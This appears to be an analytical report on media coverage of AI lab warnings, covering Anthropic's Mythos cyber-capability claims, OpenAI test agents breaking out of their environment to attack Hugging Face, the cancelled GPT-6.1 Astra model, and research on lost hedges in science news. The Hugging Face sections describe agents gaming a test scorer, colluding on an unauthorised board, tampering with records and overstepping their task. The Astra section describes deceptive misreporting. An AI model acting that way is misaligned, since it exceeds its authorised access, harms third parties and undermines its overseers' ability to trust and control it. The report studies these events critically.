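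It is less certain that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws disclosed by 21 large organisations rose after the model's release, and by May it was 262 per cent above its 2025 level. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

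The day after the announcement, Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the Firefox test had been run with an important protection switched off. He was right, but this does not explain the later results on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Mythos Preview did best on ExploitBench, where models have to attack that software with its standard protections on.

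Marcus and Newport both argued that small, freely downloadable models could do much of what Mythos did. Their evidence was an experiment by the security company AISLE, in which eight such models recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised. But AISLE had shown the models the faulty code directly, often with hints. In its report, which a reader quoted beneath Newport's post, AISLE calls the results an "upper bound" on what the models would achieve if they had to search a whole program alone. The same reader pointed out that Newport had counted the experiment twice, because he separately cited the chief executive of Hugging Face, who was describing AISLE's work.

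Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Whether he is right depends on whether the models are compared per attempt or per dollar. Mythos Preview was better per attempt, and the security firm XBOW found that it missed 42 per cent fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. But XBOW also found that giving GPT-5.5 more time often produced equal or better results for less money, as The Decoder reported.

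### What did the AI Security Institute find?

The AI Security Institute is a British government body that tests advanced models. Its results are the best early evidence on Mythos from an organisation that was neither selling nor buying it.

In April the AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview a series of capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 per cent of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier. The institute also ran The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack.

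Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. It failed on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary computer systems, so its skill on the industrial ones wasn't really tested.

The institute stated the limits of these results. The model began with access to the network, and the testers told it to attack. Nobody was defending the network, and actions that would have set off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own, but the institute could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

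Computing ran the headline *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, but the quoted word does not appear in the institute's post. The post calls the model "a step up" in a field where performance was already improving quickly.

A month later the AI Security Institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten, the same as the earlier Mythos. According to Epoch AI, this explains some of the disagreement about hype, because people who said that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos were often comparing it with the earlier version, which was weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received.

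In February the institute had estimated that the length of security tasks that models could reliably complete was doubling every 4.7 months. In the retest, both new models were well ahead of that trend. But only six of the institute's tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the institute could tell that the model exceeded what its tasks could measure, but not by how much. It did not know whether the jump was a one-off, and it still had no results for defended networks.

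The institute's tests make it hard to argue that Mythos was only a marketing exercise, but they also don't support Friedman's picture of any criminal being able to break into any major system. Marcus, whose position between the two has held up fairly well, called the demonstration a proof of concept and a reason to get "our regulatory and technical house in order", but not an immediate threat.

### What happened after the warning

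On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need very strong safeguards, which the company had not yet built and, to its knowledge, no other developer had either. One week later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* pointed out that the company had released a public version less than three months after finding no existing safeguards sufficient.

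The details suggest that Anthropic could release Fable 5 so soon because it accepted a filter that blocks too much, which a company can build sooner than a precise one. Fable 5 automatically passes risky requests about hacking or biology to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and an Anthropic manager told Axios that this would also catch some legitimate work. In its 2 June post, Anthropic had described the difficulty as making safeguards both strong and precise. Still, a sceptic could reasonably take the release as a sign that the restriction had never been necessary, and nobody reading that post would have expected a release within days.

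On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restricted version of the same model. Both returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order shows that officials were willing to act, but it did not measure the model's danger, so it does not prove that the April warning was correct.

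Anthropic's figures on reports and patches show how the attempt to fix flaws in open-source software has gone. The May figures are from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
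| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower number of fixes, 217, which is how many flaws Anthropic's public ledger marked as "fixed". Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the figure of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers have patched without answering Anthropic's report. The lower count therefore understates how many flaws the project has fixed, though Anthropic should make the two counts easier to reconcile.

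The coverage also simplified VulnCheck's criticism. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported under a subheading that only 217 flaws had been "publicly fixed" after seven months. Both counts cover only flaws in open-source software that Anthropic reported itself, and leave out flaws in its partners' own software. Mozilla alone had fixed 271 flaws by May.

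The slow pace is still a failure of the plan. Anthropic acknowledges in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that by October it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. By then it had also sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which shifts the checking to people who are often volunteers. Curl's maintainers received 45 reports. Poireault writes that of the 34 they had analysed by early November, 19 were not security flaws and six were of low severity.

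The small number of fixes, which critics have used as evidence of hype, is a better measure of how the programme is working than of the danger. Attackers can still exploit a real flaw until it is patched, so slow repairs would increase the risk. The rejected reports are better evidence for the critics, because a mistaken report adds work without revealing any danger.

VulnCheck also argued that "the danger narrative isn't adding up" because, of the 442 CVEs it had traced to Anthropic by 9 November, it knew of only two that attackers had exploited. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) had reported a similarly low share for AI-discovered flaws in general. But Anthropic had told maintainers privately about the flaws VulnCheck counted, so that they could fix them before attackers learned of them. If the programme worked perfectly, the number exploited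 would be close to zero. Flaws that defenders found first are therefore a poor test of the April warning, which was about what attackers could do with such a model.

Figures for all software are more relevant, but mixed. In August, VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the number of catalogued flaws had risen sharply while the number exploited was not growing from year to year. This counts against the more alarming predictions. In September, however, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that AI was measurably changing the pace of exploitation as well as discovery. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, cites a finding from Google's research that half of the flaws discovered with AI let an attacker run their own code on someone else's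 machine.

It is too early to say that the prediction behind the restriction was wrong. Anthropic wrote on 2 June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within six to twelve months, and that some might release them without safeguards. That window opened only in December 2026. Until then, most people had access to such abilities only through filters, or not at all. The absence of a disaster so far could mean that the risk is small, or that the restrictions have held back a larger one.

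### Do warnings that seem unfulfilled weaken later ones?

Many people will not wait for that evidence and may already regard Mythos as another warning that did not come true. The false-alarm effect is the loss of belief in later warnings after earlier ones seem not to have come true. Researchers have studied it most closely in weather forecasting, where they can check whether a tornado followed a warning.

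Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, using a statistical model to separate the effect of false alarms from other influences on deaths and injuries. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people and injured between 14 and 32 per cent more. Simmons and Sutter did not ask people what they believed, so the study cannot show that lost trust was the reason.

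Surveys have given conflicting answers. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports a survey of 804 people in tornado-prone regions. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action, but a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict how many false alarms its residents thought there had been. It is unclear how false alarms could have changed people's behaviour if they had not noticed them.

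Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys with 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no link between a county's actual false alarm rate for tornado warnings and how people responded to them. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so many people evidently keep responding to warnings that are usually wrong. The surveys relied on people's own reports, which may make their behaviour sound more responsible than it is.

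*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night. Salting cost money, but the penalty was large if untreated roads froze. Participants were less willing to follow advice that had produced more false alarms, though slightly reducing the number of false alarms made no significant difference. Giving them the probability of freezing made them more willing to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

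The weather studies suggest that false alarms can weaken later warnings, but that the effect is often modest and easy to overstate. None of them tested warnings about technology, and the effect could be stronger for AI. Unlike forecasters, labs sell the thing they warn about, so people can put a failed warning down to dishonesty as well as error. Labs also issue few prominent warnings, so each one may count for more. But the effect could also be weaker, because the people who act on a warning like the one about Mythos are mostly officials and security staff, who can look at test results before deciding, whereas ordinary people have to take shelter within minutes of a tornado warning.

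Tornado warnings and lab warnings differ most in how people decide that a warning was false. Sheltering from a tornado does not stop it, so anyone can check afterwards whether it came. Restricting a model or repairing software may prevent the harm, and then a successful precaution looks the same as an unnecessary one. If a lab said only that it was unsure, the absence of harm does not prove it wrong, though many people thought it did in the case of GPT-2.

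## Does the reporting change when a lab discloses an incident or stops a release?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In September, OpenAI shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in safety tests. Journalists could report both as events, whereas precautionary statements usually describe only possibilities. The break-in also made it hard to argue that such risks were imaginary. But many reports were no more careful about cause and intent than earlier ones had been about danger, and some gave the agents motives that nobody had established.

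### The first reports of the break-in

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked its systems, but did not yet know whose agent it was. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) said its own models were responsible. It had been testing how well the models could hack, with their safeguards reduced, in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI called its findings "preliminary" but was more confident about motive, writing that "all evidence suggests" the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test, and that they had broken into Hugging Face to obtain the solutions.

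Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, reported for the broadcaster DW that OpenAI had said its models "went rogue". A Reuters story published by FBC News as *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) also attributed those words to OpenAI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) instead reported that OpenAI had said the models "inadvertently hacked" Hugging Face. OpenAI's post contains neither "rogue" nor "inadvertently".

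"Rogue" and "inadvertently" are both partly right. The agents went well beyond their task, so "rogue" fits in that sense, but it is misleading if it suggests rebellion, because they were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them. "Inadvertently" fits OpenAI's part, since the company did not intend the attack. It is a poor description of what the agents did, because they worked on the attack for days and some noted in their written reasoning that it was probably unauthorised.

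Other journalists avoided both words. KQED explained that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but had not told them to break into another company's servers. The Record attributed the account to the companies in its headline, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It also quoted Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, who saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, a judgement about the company that did not explain the agents' behaviour. On 29 July Fortune (2026) separated what was known from what was not, and noted a correction saying that another company, Modal, had not had its infrastructure compromised.

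It was hard even to establish who noticed the attack first. OpenAI said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* cited Reuters' sources as saying that the company had no idea what had happened until after the attack was over. These accounts can both be true, because OpenAI's later timeline dates its own security alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

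### What METR could say about motive

In late July, METR, an independent evaluator, sent two staff members to OpenAI along with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days there over three visits and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and written reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to one another on a message board without permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

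METR wrote that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by learning how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the answers. But they believed the scorer would also check whether they had found them by the intended method, so they looked for a way to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, still called attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. It added that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer, because of how they believed the scoring worked. The two accounts differ mainly in emphasis, and the hundreds of agents may have had different motives. METR found that agents joined partly to help the others. OpenAI described some agents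 that refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

A week after OpenAI's first announcement, The Decoder wrote that the agents broke in "to steal solutions for a cybersecurity benchmark". This fairly summarized OpenAI's account at the time, but left out that the findings were preliminary. The overconfidence began with OpenAI, which wrote "all evidence suggests" only two days after the security alert that started its investigation.

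METR had good reasons to write "seemed". It inferred motive largely from the agents' written reasoning, which can be incomplete. It also had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents it called "often-unreliable". OpenAI had chosen the period under investigation and could remove confidential material, though METR said any important removals were marked. METR's remit did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, so even a firm finding about motive would not have explained why the agents behaved this way.

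Some of the August coverage went further than METR's findings. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* reported that models had "attempted to cover their tracks" by deleting or altering records. METR found tampering in about 7 per cent of the agent records it evaluated, all of it small in scale, though it could not rule out having missed some. In the cases it saw, the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automatic scorer, not humans. Readers would probably take "cover their tracks" to mean that the agents were hiding from OpenAI's staff, which would be a more worrying kind of deception.

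On 6 August, a Fortune (2026) headline described agents passing "secret notes", but the article said only that they "appeared to decide on their own" to work together. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) used "rogue" without qualification, yet the same headline said OpenAI had still not disclosed some things.

### "Warning shot" or "entirely foreseeable"?

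In its August post, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It said the incident was evidence that, without proper safeguards, agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". A warning shot normally hits nobody, but these agents got into a real company's systems and obtained some private data. The phrase draws attention to future dangers and away from OpenAI's part in this incident.

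OpenAI disclosed more about that part in the rest of the post. It had run these tests without some of the safeguards and monitoring it uses elsewhere. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an unauthorised message board. OpenAI estimated that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It was less sure about the causes in training, and wrote that rewarding certain kinds of cheating "may have contributed".

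California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that news reports and OpenAI's "self-serving statements" had evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had chosen to test models it "knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The complaint treats the danger as real and urgent rather than as hype, and objects to accounts that blame the software for the company's decisions.

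California still has to prove these allegations. OpenAI has admitted that safeguards were missing and that there were early signs, which gives the allegations some support, but those signs may have been much less clear in May than they look now. California also points out in its complaint that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, so OpenAI's statements about what AI might do are now part of the case about what it knew. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a lab to issue fewer warnings.

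Several reports on the lawsuit used the word "rogue", which the complaint had rejected. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) said the state was alleging that OpenAI endangered the public "when its agents went rogue". Bonk's (2026) Engadget headline, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, used the word without comment. CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) put it in quotation marks, which at least marks the description as someone else's. Huo's (2026) summary for NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, avoided the word and attributed "entirely foreseeable" to the attorney general.

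Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, carefully attributed the allegations and included OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem found at every major lab. But the article dropped one uncertainty about intent. The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped, while Smalley wrote that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI "ignored obvious signs". Ignoring an obvious sign is closer to recklessness than missing one, which may be carelessness.

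Officials in other states also changed the story. OpenAI describes the experimental model as an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. The Iowa Attorney General wrote that OpenAI had "unleashed" the model, and the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* said that OpenAI had "released" it. Someone who read only the Pennsylvania statement could reasonably think the public had been using the model.

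### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. Ray (2026) kept the mild wording of the explanation in the headline, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had fallen short of company standards. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports Jain as saying that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether a model stays within its given scope and the other of how it reports its actions. The Journal described the problem as more deceptive behaviour and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

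These accounts are compatible, since a model that often misreports its actions could be called deceptive. But a model can also misreport an action through error, and a poor score alone does not show which happened. Several retellings did not allow for error. Gangwar (2026) had the firmest headline, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, although the summary below it said "reportedly" and "per reports". Moon (2026) kept "reportedly" in the headline, *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, but gave deception as the reason. The article's summary, which credits the New York Times, says only that the model did not meet safety standards.

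Jain was talking about alignment, but Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, presented the problem as one of security. That would suggest to most readers that attackers could break into the model or use it to break into something else. Hale also wrote in the summary that "GPT-6.1" was likely to face delays, but the problem affected only one model in that series. Wheatley (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*, reported that OpenAI released another the same day.

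Readers could check very little of this. Labs normally don't publish a system card for a release they cancel, and the news reports did not include the test materials or the standard the model had missed. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) linked to a Reddit discussion of the Journal's story instead of the story itself.

Without figures, "worse than its predecessor" could mean slightly worse or much worse. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that GPT-6 Astra had gone beyond its authorised target in 0 per cent of cases on a test inspired by the Hugging Face incident. If OpenAI used a similar test on GPT-6.1 Astra, the newer model would count as worse whether it overstepped in 1 per cent of runs or in 50 per cent. "Didn't quite meet the bar" suggests the lower rate and "lied, cheated" suggests the higher, and readers had no way to tell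 which was more accurate.

### Did the charge of hype go away?

The break-in was difficult to dismiss as publicity because Hugging Face, the victim, had reported it before OpenAI did and had no obvious reason to advertise another company's hacking skills. Even Willison (2026), who called it an "accidental cyber-attack", did not question that it had happened. None of these reports treats the attack as invented, but a few examples cannot show whether dismissals as hype became less common overall.

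The incident also made later warnings more believable. When OpenAI said in August that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) carefully kept "cannot rule out" in its first sentence, but then called the news the "latest sign" of rapidly advancing capabilities. Three days later, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) listed the break-in among recent events that were forcing labs to rethink their assumptions about safety. It was reasonable to group these events, but doing so could make the doubt about Astra seem settled. OpenAI had said in July that the attack involved no model planned for upcoming release, so the attack was evidence about what such agents can do but did not test Astra itself.

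Some outlets remained suspicious of OpenAI's motives. The Android Authority headline accusing the company of seizing on "rogue AI fears" appeared in September, after the attack. Gizchina's summary of the GPT-6.1 Astra story called the decision "strange" coming from OpenAI, even though a company gives up more by cancelling a launch than by issuing a warning.

OpenAI also gave sceptics grounds for doubt. Eight days after it called the incident a "warning shot", it launched GPT-6 Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". To support this claim, it compared Astra's score of 0 per cent on the new test with 48 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. Sol was tested without its usual safeguards. OpenAI was using its own security failure to help sell its next product, though the result may well reflect a real improvement.

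## At what point between lab and reader is the uncertainty lost?

A lab's statement usually goes through several stages before it reaches the public, and a hedge can disappear at any of them. The lab writes a full document and then a summary or launch post, and it often briefs journalists in advance. The first articles and headlines appear, other outlets rewrite them, and people share the story on social media or ask a chatbot to summarise it. Research on science news suggests that much of the uncertainty is lost before a journalist starts writing, and some of it afterwards, although people tend to blame journalists.

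### The lab's own summary

Labs are most likely to keep their hedges in the full document, which has room for them. The main risk there is that readers won't find them, as with the footnote on containment in the Mythos card. A summary or launch post has less room, and the lab has to fit any hedges alongside whatever it most wants to announce. For example, Anthropic was firmer about weapons risks at the front of its Fable 5.1 card than thirteen pages later.

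University press offices face the same pressure, and researchers have measured the result. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the journal articles behind them and with any news stories about the research, 668 in all.

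They checked whether press releases gave more direct advice than the article, claimed causes from correlations, or applied animal results to people. They graded causal claims on a seven-point scale. "Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" is low on the scale, saying that wine "might increase" the risk is higher, and saying that it "increases" the risk is at the top. A press release counted as exaggerated if its main claim ranked higher than the article's.

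| Type of exaggeration | Press releases containing it | News stories containing it when the press release did | News stories containing it when the press release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Stronger claim about a cause | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Animal result applied to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

On these figures, about seven in ten news stories that overstated a cause followed a press release that had already done so. The journalists share the blame, because they could have checked the journal article and mostly did not correct the press release. But Sumner and colleagues hold the scientists mostly responsible, since scientists normally approve a press release before the university sends it.

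The study is observational, so it can't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration. Some journal articles may themselves prompt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. However, Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) found very similar results for causal claims when they repeated the study on newer press releases, and *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news* cites matching results for leading journals and for Dutch universities. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, then tested the causal link in a randomised trial of reworded press releases.

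University press releases that exaggerated didn't clearly get more coverage. News outlets covered 57 per cent of those that overstated a causal claim and 50 per cent of those that did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some of the changes these researchers counted may not matter to readers. Bratton and colleagues describe earlier work in which readers did not consistently distinguish "might cause" from "linked to" or "associated with". When researchers stopped counting changes from one of these phrases to another, exaggeration rates fell, but news stories still followed press releases closely.

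Like a university, an AI lab both does research and publicises it. But referees check a journal article before it appears, whereas a lab mostly decides for itself what its system card claims, so the card is a less reliable standard than an article for judging a summary. And while a university wants its findings to look important, a lab wants its model to look both powerful and safe, so its summary could drop a hedge from a reassurance as easily as from a warning.

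### Briefings and interviews

Journalists who receive an advance briefing have to write quickly, and they want something to quote. They may leave out a hedge even when the briefing includes it. Several early articles about GPT-2, for example, omitted OpenAI's doubt about withholding the model.

Lab staff can also make a stronger claim in an interview than the lab made in writing, as Jack Clark did about GPT-2 and Logan Graham did about Mythos. A reporter who quotes the interview has not distorted anything. The evidence for this comes from individual cases, because the studies of science news compared written texts and did not examine what scientists told reporters in private.

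### What journalists do with doubt

Scientists often complain that reporters sound too sure. *Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) reports interviews with researchers who study how people use computers. One said that reporters "often will talk with much more certainty" because their audience wants a lesson it can use. In the researcher's example, reporters turn a cautious finding about deception into a rule for spotting liars.

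However, *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications* (Pei and Jurgens, 2021), a large comparison of papers and news, found that news reports described findings with less certainty, on average, than the abstracts of the same papers.

To measure certainty, the researchers trained people to rate how sure a sentence sounded on a six-point scale. They then trained a language model on about 1,500 of the rated findings, so that it could score far more text than people could read. The model's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.70, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler measure, the number of hedges in a sentence, correlated with the ratings at only 0.55, partly because a sentence can express doubt without any hedging words, for instance by saying that "further research is necessary" to learn whether one thing causes another.

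Pei and Jurgens applied the model to 431,000 findings but used most of them for other comparisons, such as between journals. The result about journalists is based on 6,586 findings that appeared in both an abstract and a news story. A program matched the two versions by their shared words, so it would have missed findings that a journalist had completely reworded, and those may have changed most.

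The extra doubt in the news was also partly harmless. Journalists were more likely to be vague about numbers, perhaps writing "roughly" in place of an exact figure. Vague numbers probably don't explain the whole difference, because they lowered the overall rating only slightly. Journalists were also more tentative about how likely something was, but they tended to drop the scientists' own expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect". Dropping these from a precautionary statement would be a serious loss, because the lab's doubt is often the main point.

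In a later study, *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), Wührl, Wright and colleagues had people with relevant degrees rate the certainty of 800 findings, both in the original version and as reported in the news or on Twitter. Certainty rose in about 33 per cent of the pairs and fell in about 27 per cent. In computer science, the field closest to AI, it rose in 43.5 per cent. The raters often disagreed, and this can produce apparent changes even when two sentences are equally certain. The small gap between rises and falls is therefore weak evidence of a bias in either direction.

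These results are more consistent with those of Sumner and colleagues than they seem. Sumner's team compared the main claims of health stories, whereas Pei and Jurgens compared matched sentences from many fields. Neither study suggests that journalists routinely remove doubt from a text that expresses it clearly. In Sumner's study, when a university's press release did not exaggerate, more than four in five news stories didn't either.

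### Why it matters where a caveat appears

The abstract is the most confident part of many papers, so a report can be more cautious than the abstract and still be too confident. Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) found signs of this in *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, which extended the comparison to the full text of papers. They trained a model to recognise when two sentences describe the same finding, even in different words, and used it to match 1.1 million pairs of sentences between 26,784 news stories and 12,147 papers. Journalists tended to lower the certainty of findings in abstracts, as Pei and Jurgens had reported, but to overstate findings discussed in limitations sections.

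Suppose raters give an abstract 5 out of 6 for certainty, a news report 4.5, and the limitations section 3. The journalist has softened the abstract, but readers will still be surer of the finding than if they had read the whole paper. Each story contributed about 41 pairs on average, so the same news sentence could produce both patterns that Wright and colleagues found. This could happen without the journalist reading the limitations and deciding to exaggerate the finding.

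Wright and colleagues scored certainty with Pei and Jurgens' model, so the two studies' agreement on abstracts is not independent confirmation. Wright and colleagues also point out that scientists may write differently in different parts of a paper. If scientists hedge heavily in the limitations section out of habit, a news report that sounds more certain may be closer to what they believe.

The same problem is likely to be worse with a system card. A card can be ten times as long as a journal article, and its important caveats may be in footnotes or in a chapter on one kind of test. Reporters on launch day have a few hours to read it. A reporter who accurately summarises the first pages can therefore overstate the lab's confidence, even if they keep every hedge in those pages. This may be why Axios described Opus 4 as a "Level 3" model.

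Measures of certainty also fail to detect when a report leaves out the conditions of a finding, which was common in the coverage of AI tests. "The model attempted blackmail in 84 per cent of runs" sounds equally certain with or without an explanation that the researchers had closed off its other options. In Pei and Jurgens' data, people rated fewer than 10 per cent of stated conditions as uncertain. Wührl and colleagues came closer to measuring this loss by asking which version of a finding was more general. The news version was more general in 42.5 per cent of pairs and less general in 28.5 per cent, a much clearer imbalance than they found for certainty.

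### Headlines

A headline has to attract attention in a few words, and "may" is easy to cut. *Causal interpretation of correlational studies* (Buhse, Rahn and colleagues, 2018) compared 176 headlines from the website of *Deutsches Ärzteblatt*, the official journal of the German Medical Association, with the articles beneath them and the studies being reported. One headline stated that fresh fruit prevents cardiovascular disease and death. The article expressed doubt that fruit alone was responsible, because the people who ate more of it were privileged in other ways.

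Of the 176 headlines, 137 stated a cause without any qualification, and in 65 of those cases the article was more cautious. The study's conclusions were exaggerated in 45 per cent of headlines and 31 per cent of articles. These reports were for doctors, so writing for specialists evidently does not prevent exaggeration.

These figures may overstate the difference for someone who reads only the beginning of an article. When an article opened with a firm claim and weakened it later, Buhse and colleagues classified the whole article by the weaker claim. Fortune's report on ChatGPT agent had this structure.

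In 67 of the 137 cases, the study's own conclusion was as firm as the headline. It would be unfair to expect headline writers to add doubt that the scientists had not expressed.

### Rewritten articles and social media

Many outlets base their stories on other outlets' reports. A writer who does this can't restore a hedge that the first report left out, and may mistake a journalist's phrase for the lab's, as one essayist did with Wired's description of GPT-2. Wright and colleagues found that general news outlets changed findings more than science and technology outlets did, perhaps because general readers need more explanation.

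Social media posts are shorter still, and people choose which ones to pass on. In an example from Wright and colleagues, a paper linked higher magnesium intake to lower risks of stroke, heart failure, diabetes and death. A Reuters story said more cautiously that magnesium-rich foods "may have health benefits", while a tweet read "#Magnesium saves lives".

In an analysis of 182,000 matched tweets and findings, organisations' accounts stayed closer to the papers than other accounts did. Verified users and people with many followers changed the findings more, so the least faithful versions may have reached the largest audiences. However, the measure counts any change in information, and some of these users may have been adding comments or explaining the finding more simply.

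The evidence on whether tweets sound more certain than news is mixed. When people compared tweets and news reports with the original papers for Wührl and colleagues, they rated both as more certain than the paper equally often. Tweets were more general than the paper in 67 per cent of cases, a much higher share than for news. The same researchers then used a model to label a much larger set, and it labelled most of the tweets as more certain than the papers. The model made many mistakes, so the human ratings are more reliable, but they cover far fewer tweets.

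Popular stories may also start from weaker research. *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the 50 health studies shared most online. According to *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, 34 per cent of the studies overstated the evidence for cause and effect, as did 48 per cent of the media articles about them. Here too, much of the overstatement occurred before journalists were involved, though the most shared studies are unlikely to be typical.

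In *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (2015), people passed information about a risk along a chain, from one person to the next. The message gradually lost its content, while the participants' sense of danger spread and grew. A lab's conditions and reasons are the kind of content such a chain would lose.

### Summaries written by AI

People increasingly learn about long documents from AI-written summaries. These summaries often make a text sound broader or more certain than it was, though they could in principle help, since a model can read an entire system card.

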